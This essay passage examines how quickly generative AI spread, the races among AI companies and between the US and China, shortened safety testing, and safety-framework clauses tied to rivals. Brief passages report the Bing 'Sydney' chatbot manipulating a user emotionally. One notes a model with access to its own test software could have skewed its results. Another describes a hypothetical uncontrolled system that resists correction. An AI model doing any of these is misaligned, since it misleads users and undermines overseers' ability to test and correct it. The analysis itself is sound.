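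Software is the critics' best example. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that products still needed vast amounts of hand-written code around the AI model, and that general-purpose models were far from replacing this work. A year later, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, some companies wrote very little code by hand, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had written about 90 percent of its own code. In Gallup data quoted in Human Progress' *Organizational AI Adoption Increases Significantly*, 77 percent of employees who use AI for coding say it has made them more productive, the joint highest share for any use.

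So Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have been wrong about how long people would keep writing this code themselves. But the products still contain the code, and the rapid change fits their broader theory quite well. Programmers, unlike people in most other work, can test what they've made and undo a mistake within minutes, so the cycle of trial and correction that took self-driving cars two decades is very short.

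The evidence on safety-critical work is weak. Bick and colleagues find that AI use is lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of this work involves care or safety, and they suggest that fear of liability may discourage use. But a chatbot cannot lift a patient or repair a brake, so many of these workers would have little use for it even without safety concerns. Clerical work provides clearer evidence, because researchers predicted that AI could do much of it, yet clerical workers use AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or modest technical skills.

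Finance seems to be a counterexample, since 63 percent of its workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, the highest share among the five large industries Allen examined. Health care lagged behind. Heavy regulation has evidently not kept AI out of banks, but the survey does not distinguish between using it to tidy up an email and using it to decide on a loan. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about uses like the loan decision, so the adoption surveys hardly test it.

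### Causes of speed other than rivalry

Several things would have made generative AI spread quickly even if OpenAI had had no competitors. Most people in rich countries already owned a phone or computer with an internet connection. In the 1980s a new computer user had to buy expensive hardware, and in the 1990s a new internet user needed a modem and a contract with a provider. Bick and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's low cost and ease of use may explain why it spread faster than personal computers or the internet. People could type requests in ordinary language, so they could begin without training.

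Employees could also start using generative AI without waiting for their employers. An office worker in 2023 could open ChatGPT in a browser, sometimes without the employer's knowledge, whereas a factory worker in 1900 could not install an electric motor. People who used AI for one purpose then tended to try others. Bick and colleagues find that workers whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too, and that use at work seems to encourage use at home.

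Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about eleven months, compared with more than 30 years at the 7 percent a year that David gives for electricity in the first half of the twentieth century. But falling prices cannot explain ChatGPT's first wave of users, who paid nothing. They probably matter more for companies that process large numbers of documents or let AI work on long programming tasks, and for AI developers, who cover the cost of free access.

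Competition may explain some of these causes. Companies competing for users have a reason to offer free versions and to cut prices, as General Electric did when it sold nuclear plants below cost. Google and Microsoft added AI to products that people already used, and by late 2024, 17 percent of working-age Americans used Google's Gemini and 14 percent used embedded tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. Some employers may be pressing their staff to use AI because they fear falling behind. But better chips and more efficient models also lower costs, and the adoption surveys cannot show how much of the price decline is due to competition.

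The timing of ChatGPT's early growth suggests that rapid adoption did not require competition between chatbots. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023. Microsoft released its own chatbot in February, and Google followed in March.

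## Competition between AI companies

ChatGPT spread before it had a serious rival, but fear of rivals influenced when OpenAI released it. In mid-November 2022, the company was preparing to release GPT-4, a much stronger model, early the next year. Executives then told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, in a column that Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reported that some executives worried another company would release a chatbot first, and that they also wanted user feedback to help improve the new model.

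### The winter of 2022 to 2023

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, from April 2023. By 2022 it had another, LaMDA. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether they were losing their lead. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", CNBC reported. Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Grant and Metz pointed out in *The New York Times* in December 2022 that advertising supplied more than 80 percent of its revenue, and that people who get a full answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on advertisements.

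Google changed course within weeks. Its managers declared a "code red", and The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that the company's whole agenda changed in nine days. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted a range of AI products immediately, and Google's top lawyer had to win over the executives who reviewed new technology for safety. Google also proposed a "green lane" for shorter reviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), while employees at Meta, the owner of Facebook, urged their company to approve AI products faster.

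| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| December 2022 | Google declares its code red. |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard. |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. |
| 8 February 2023 | Google's parent company, Alphabet, loses $100 billion in market value. |
| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft limits Bing conversations to five turns. |
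| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to some users. |

Bing's problems appeared within days. In a long conversation with Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him that his marriage was unhappy (Mollman, 2023). Other users got wrong answers to simple questions about the current year. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to respond in a tone its designers had not intended. The company then limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty turns per day, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*.

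A tester could have found this fault by talking to the chatbot for an evening. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI, Microsoft's supplier, had advised the company to move more slowly and train the model further, according to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team.

Google's chatbot Bard made its first public mistake in an advertisement, where it credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9 percent. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, by Coulter and Bensinger, cites an analyst who said Google had rushed the announcement because it was scrambling to catch up.

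According to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), one Google employee who tried Bard called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its instructions for landing a plane would lead to a crash. In March, two reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Jen Gennai, who ran their team, removed that recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes in the review and added risks they had missed. Senior managers then approved a limited release with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

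The most direct evidence of a lower standard comes from a meeting Gennai held in December, after the code red. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Gennai told her team that child safety still required 100 percent, but that 80 or 85 percent might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. The team might otherwise have held out for 99 percent. Gennai linked this compromise to the need to release products faster.

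Microsoft's haste is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had seen OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022 and was already pushing every product team to use AI. Microsoft broke up most of one of its largest AI ethics teams in October, before ChatGPT came out, and laid off the rest the following March. But it may still have been racing Google, which had dominated search for two decades. In an email that March, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to offer a product usually wins. Natasha Crampton, who was responsible for AI ethics at Microsoft, said that six years of preparation had let the company move quickly and carefully, and that hundreds of employees still worked on AI ethics.

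In 2025, Pichai said that Google's chatbot had still had many problems and that, without ChatGPT, the company would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He had an interest in suggesting that Google was never far behind, so the real delay might have been longer.

### Testing time before release

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the work, reported that testers had only days to assess the company's newer models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The model being tested was o3, which OpenAI released later that month. A year earlier, staff had planned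 the launch party for GPT-4o before they knew whether it was safe to release, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

Short tests matter most for dangers that are hard to find. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, Windows Central also reports. Suppose a team takes 60 days on average to find a particular danger and is equally likely to find it on any day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is

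$$1 - e^{-t/60}$$

which is 95 percent after six months but only 11 percent after a week.

OpenAI's main reply was that it had automated many of its tests. To fit six months of work into a week, testing would have to go about 26 times as fast. That is plausible for a fixed list of questions, which a computer can put to a model overnight, but less plausible when people have to think of new ways to misuse a model, try them and follow up on anything odd.

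The report also criticised OpenAI's choice of which models to test. The company had promised to train special versions of its models, for example on biological data, to see what a determined person could get out of them, but it had done this only for older and weaker models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. It also sometimes tested unfinished versions, known as checkpoints, rather than the model it released. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

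Developers report their safety tests in documents called system cards or model cards, and in 2025 several arrived late. OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research on 2 February and the system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August. When a card is late, outsiders can't check the tests before people start using the model, though the tests themselves may have been done on time.

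Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, usually publishes a model's system card on the day of release. According to the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, staff were short of time, so they used the model itself to fix the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that a model with harmful aims could have used this access to influence its own results.

Anthropic slightly delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for safety testing, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. In February 2025, days before the planned release, its safety staff worried that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. The company was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and rivals were releasing models of their own. The testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told them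 that they would not do a good job on that schedule. After almost a week of work with outside biosecurity experts, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

Amodei called even this short delay "painful" because of the competition. The episode, known largely from his own account, shows that a chief executive can override the schedule. It leaves open what Anthropic would have done if the tests had gone badly and repairs had taken six months.

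### Safety policies that mention rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race that would leave no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and help any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did.

More recent policies, usually called safety frameworks, cover the opposite case, in which a careless rival gets ahead. They list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework said that if another company reached such a capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of its rules might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

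OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, within days of the *Financial Times* report. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. When a journalist from Obsolete asked about the shortened tests, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new framework.

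The reasoning behind these clauses is that withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. This is reasonable for a single danger and two equally capable models. But harms can add up, because each company's model may fail in its own way, so a second badly guarded model gives a criminal another chance. If every large developer has such a clause, one careless company can give all the others a reason to lower their standards. OpenAI's last condition limits how far it can lower its own, since they must stay above those of the rival that prompted the change, though they could end up only slightly above.

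Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. It drops the earlier clause about lowering safeguards but gives competition a larger role.

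### How much of the change rivalry explains

Much of the evidence about motives comes from people inside the companies. Fifteen current and former employees spoke to The New York Times about Microsoft and Google, and eighteen spoke to Bloomberg about Google. Unhappy employees are probably more likely to talk to reporters. Some people at Google also told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But the code red, Schillace's email and Gennai's advice about scores are harder to dismiss, because they record what managers told their staff at the time.

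The timing of releases also points to rivalry. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, and two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red. According to Goldman, he postponed plans for advertising and promised a new model for the following week. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day. No company can build a large model in ten days, so rivalry in these cases affected when a nearly finished model came out. Altman's memo also put more people to work on improving ChatGPT. Goldman's account does not suggest that OpenAI cut its safety tests as a result.

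Testing would probably have become shorter even without competition. OpenAI released at least seven language models in 2025, about one every seven weeks. Many were modest updates to models it had already tested, and such updates need less testing than a new system. But seven weeks is much longer than the few days testers described, and companies release updates so often partly because their rivals do.

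More time would not have solved every problem. In 2024, long after the first winter's rush, Google had to apologise for historically inaccurate pictures generated by Gemini, and its search engine displayed advice to eat glue and rocks.

Competition seems to have brought some releases forward by weeks or months, which is far too little to explain why ChatGPT spread so much faster than the telephone. It may have had a larger effect through investment. ChatGPT's success led to a surge of funding, including Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and this money paid for the larger models that followed.

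*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics", the risk that companies or states in a race will release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards.

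The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm to society, so the estimate includes economic disasters in which nobody dies. With practical safeguards in place, competitive dynamics was no longer among the five risks the experts put above 10 percent, though it stayed above 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures are averages of the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. The definition of the risk also assumes that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the study shows how much experts worry about the problem but can't confirm that it exists.

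### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also raise standards, a process he calls a race to the top. In his account, one company adopts a good practice and publishes its methods so others can copy them. Talented people prefer to work there, and customers and journalists notice too. When someone turns down a rival to join Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the rival which practice decided it. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

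Safety frameworks may have spread among AI companies by imitation. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so imitation was only one of the pressures. Clauses allowing exceptions when rivals are careless spread among the same companies, which suggests that companies can copy exceptions as easily as safeguards.

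Staff and customers can reward AI companies only for things they can see and care about. AIG's chief executive told Bloomberg Businessweek that the insurance company chose Anthropic partly because its models cited their sources accurately. An insurer benefits directly from accurate citations, but it gains much less from a week of testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, because those tests mostly protect people who are not customers.

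Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy has a drawback. A company in the lead can do more to raise other companies' standards, but taking the lead also pushes the whole field to move faster. He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and writes that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He now also wants laws that would set safety requirements and limit the pace of development, so he evidently doesn't expect good examples to be enough.

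### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has defended early release as a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, Altman argued that releasing AI in small steps gives people, governments and institutions time to understand it and lets them learn from using real systems. If developers kept their models secret for years, the public would meet a far more powerful system without having used the weaker ones. Release also shows developers how people use and misuse a product. Microsoft made the same point about Bing, writing that it could not build such a product "solely in the lab".

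Events in the first winter partly support this. By the time GPT-4 came out, millions of people had spent three and a half months with a weaker chatbot, and schools had begun to decide what to do about it. Microsoft found Bing's fault through its users and limited the damage within ten days. The rare side effects of the Covid-19 vaccines also became apparent only in wide use.

Gradual release works well when a mistake is visible and the company can undo it. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, a later update cannot take them back. Releases must also be far enough apart for people to learn from each one, and competition tends to shorten the gaps. ChatGPT gave the public an early look at the technology, but it also led Google to hurry. A cautious step by one company can therefore speed up the others.

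Companies can reduce these problems by starting with a small group, as drug companies do in the first phase of a trial. Microsoft called its Bing release a limited preview, but it included people in 169 countries. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organisations could use it to repair their own systems before criminals had anything similar.

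### Penalties for careless companies

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe races to the bottom as a common problem with a well-known solution. Their examples are American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, clothing factories and early aviation. In each case, companies saved money on safety while workers or customers suffered the consequences, and buyers could not easily tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Inspections, liability and labelling ended these races by making companies bear more of the consequences.

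Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI is the self-driving car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, expanded cautiously and became the leader, with the best safety record. Uber was more careless. One of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and it gave up the business in 2020. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded aggressively until October 2023, when California suspended its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped Waymo succeed. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, has also been aggressive. It faced lawsuits and investigations when they wrote, but they could not yet tell how much its approach would hurt the company.

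California could punish Cruise quickly because the company needed a permit to put its cars on the road. Bing and Bard needed no permit, so any quick penalty had to come from customers or investors. Investors did punish Google for Bard's mistake, but Coulter and Bensinger report that investors were also disappointed by Google's presentation and worried that the company was falling behind Microsoft. The $100 billion loss therefore gave Google reason both to check its facts and to hurry.

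Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets do not always work this way. Social media companies copied TikTok's heavy use of recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators did much to stop them, partly because it is very hard to prove that an algorithm harmed someone. The cause of a car crash is easier to trace. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media, and want governments to collect evidence early and regulate each industry separately. They also concede that regulators could act too late if people adopted AI very quickly for dangerous tasks, but they had seen no example of this as of 2025.

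## Rivalry between the United States and China

A government can end a race between companies by giving them all the same rule, as the United States did with medicines. No authority can impose a common rule on the United States and China, so opponents of slowing AI down often argue that American caution would let China win. They assume that both countries are racing towards the same goal, but the two countries' official plans only partly support that assumption.

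### What the two governments want

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set world standards and gain economically and militarily. It calls for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, sales of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. But it also identifies slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck, and it contains no programme for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

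A commission that advises Congress had gone further in 2024, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this recommendation and President Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, mostly to spread AI through the economy. The plan sets targets of more than 70 percent use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030 in six areas, including science, industry and public services. These percentages are vague, since an agent that drafts emails might count the same as one that runs a production line.

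China wants to lead in AI as well as use it. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than the government. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

China's AI Plus initiative could well speed up deployment, because officials and state-owned firms have adoption targets to meet. But a government might set such targets to raise productivity at home even without a rival, so the targets are weak evidence that rivalry is speeding up deployment.

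### How far behind China is

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. By late 2026 the best public Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones.

Epoch's estimate combines many tests, because few models have taken all the same ones. Its formula for the score that model *m* gets on test *b* is another S-curve:

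$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch fits all the scores together to put every model on one scale. The gap is the time between the first American model to reach a given capability and the first Chinese model to match it.

Comparing scores on a single date can be misleading. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that China's gap with the United States on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Part of that fall may have come from the test becoming too easy. In Epoch's formula with *a* = 1, a model 3 units above a test's difficulty scores 95 percent and one 2 units above scores 88 percent. If both improve by 3 units, they score 99.8 and 99.3 percent, so the gap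 shrinks from seven points to less than half a point even though the difference in capability is the same.

Measuring the gap as a lag in months avoids this problem but has others. It covers only released models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. Companies can also prepare their models for well-known tests. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and American analysts badly misjudged the Soviet Union even when they were counting missiles.

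*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises another difficulty, which is deciding what counts as a lead. By the estimates it cites, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. But China could have AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and might be ahead in robotics. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) says that China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

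### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Later rules have both tightened and loosened these limits. In December 2025, for example, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

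A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip may still be able to rent one in another country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against this. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran and Russia. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it also requires licences for sales to five more countries.

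American export controls on chips are meant to slow China's AI development. If they work, they give American companies more time to test their models without losing their lead. The controls also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to find methods that need fewer chips, such as learning from American models.

### Copying and the value of being first

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a version of Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive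 because developers could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. American officials had already complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

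An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and it still needs computing power. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models.

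Copying changes how much a company gains by hurrying. Suppose an American company releases a model at time *r*. A Chinese company would match it independently at time *T*, or by copying it within *c* months of the release. The American lead then lasts

$$\text{lead} = \min(T - r,\; c)$$

Suppose a Chinese company needs twelve months to match an American company's model on its own, or four months by copying the model's answers. Releasing the model today gives the American company a four-month lead. Releasing it eight months from now gives the same lead, because nobody can copy the model's answers until people outside the company can use it. The American company could spend those eight months on testing without shortening its lead.

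A company that held back a model for eight months would lose sales in that time, and another American company might release first. If a lead lasts only four months, a company that wants to stay ahead also has a reason to release new models more often. Copying therefore gives companies less reason to rush any one model but more reason to keep releasing new ones. It may also encourage them to keep their best models for internal use, where rivals cannot query them. Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is largest.

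### The case against slowing down

Many people who worry about China think advanced AI could decide wars, by directing drones or disabling an enemy's computer networks, and could make a dictatorship last much longer. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides, and AI could take over much of their work. If so, a Chinese lead might do permanent harm, whereas voters can correct a democratic government's mistake at an election. A promise from Beijing to slow down would offer little protection, because outsiders could not easily check it.

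Even supporters of a slowdown take this seriously. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Bauschard quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. If they slowed down more, he writes, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily. A seven-month lead would allow about seven months of delay in total.

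In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same idea to argue for speed. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that a healthy lead gives the United States "room to maneuver", because it can give up part of that lead to work on safety when the most dangerous work begins. A country that is only just ahead cannot stop to fix a problem without risking its lead. Leavy argues that requiring inspections and a way to withdraw faulty models would hurt American open-weight models in particular, and that developing countries would then build on Chinese ones.

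Amodei's argument depends on China continuing to advance while the United States waits. If Chinese models have caught up mainly through distillation, as American officials believe, an American slowdown would slow China too, because a company that trains its models on a rival's answers can get close to the rival but will struggle to overtake it. The argument is stronger if distillation has mattered less.

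Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American lead in AI would improve safety. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to use its lead to set up an international safety regime, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. China might also attack before the lead became decisive, or refuse to accept American terms afterwards. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator within the United States.

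### Doubts about the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. If officials believe that a rival is rushing ahead, they become less willing to share safety research or discuss common rules. Their rival sees this and draws the same conclusion about them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished this danger from the risks of an actual race, such as neglected safety, and from the risks of one side winning and gaining too much power.

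In later work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues find little evidence of such a race in China's public statements or behaviour, and they note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government treats their growth as a matter of national security. In August 2026, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

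A warning that China is racing the United States to develop AI can be true even if a company profits from it. China's public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government would be unlikely to announce a secret programme. But Americans have overestimated a rival before, when they believed that Germany was ahead in building an atomic bomb although it had no industrial programme to make one. China could also start racing because it believes the United States already is, which would make the warning true.

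The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a different objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise mainly through general-purpose technologies, whose benefits go to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. A common view is instead that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and Britain trained outstanding scientists, but the United States overtook both. Ding attributes this largely to its greater number of ordinary mechanical engineers who could bring new machine tools and production methods into many industries.

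In Ding's theory, a seven-month lead with the best model matters little if factories and offices take decades to learn to use it. Training large numbers of people and helping ordinary firms adopt the technology matter more. AI Plus fits this theory better than a crash programme for superintelligence would. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China has been much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them, so it would not necessarily win such a contest.

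If AI could improve itself quickly, or give one country a decisive weapon, a short lead might matter before the technology had spread widely. Ding's examples, such as machine tools, don't rule this out, because they are all technologies that people had to put to work themselves.

### Effects on releases and rules

The clearest case of Chinese competition affecting American releases came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public system and was free to download. A week later DeepSeek's chatbot was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, on 31 January and Deep Research two days later. Altman had already announced on 17 January that o3-mini would come within about two weeks, so DeepSeek cannot have brought that release forward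 by much.

This was competition between companies that happened to be in different countries. Altman might have reacted the same way to a model from California.

Governments do more to affect the speed of releases through their rules. In September 2026, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But concern about security can also slow companies down. In June 2026, the same administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Rivalry with China gives American officials a reason to resist safety rules, but it can also be a reason to control who gets a powerful model.

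### The "triple risk" of a race

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: it could lose the race, it could start a war, or either side could win by building a system that nobody can control.

A government that feared its rival was months away from a decisive advantage might attack first, especially if it saw the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes this more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might be tempted to let software control the launch of nuclear weapons.

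There are good reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Both have nuclear weapons, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Espionage might also make any lead short-lived.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest risk. A system might pursue goals its developers never intended and resist attempts to correct it. A race would leave each side less time to prevent this and give it a reason to keep its safety research secret. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. The risk would then come from both countries, since an uncontrolled system built by either could harm everyone.

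The case for racing and this case against it both assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain enormous power. If Ding is right that power comes slowly through wide use, a country would gain less by being first and would have less reason to take terrible risks to get there.

Rendall and colleagues recommend cooperation that does not depend on an agreement to slow down. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing it benefited the United States, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A country that finds a reliable way to control advanced AI has a similar reason to share it, although some safety methods might also help a rival build more capable systems.

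### Contacts between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

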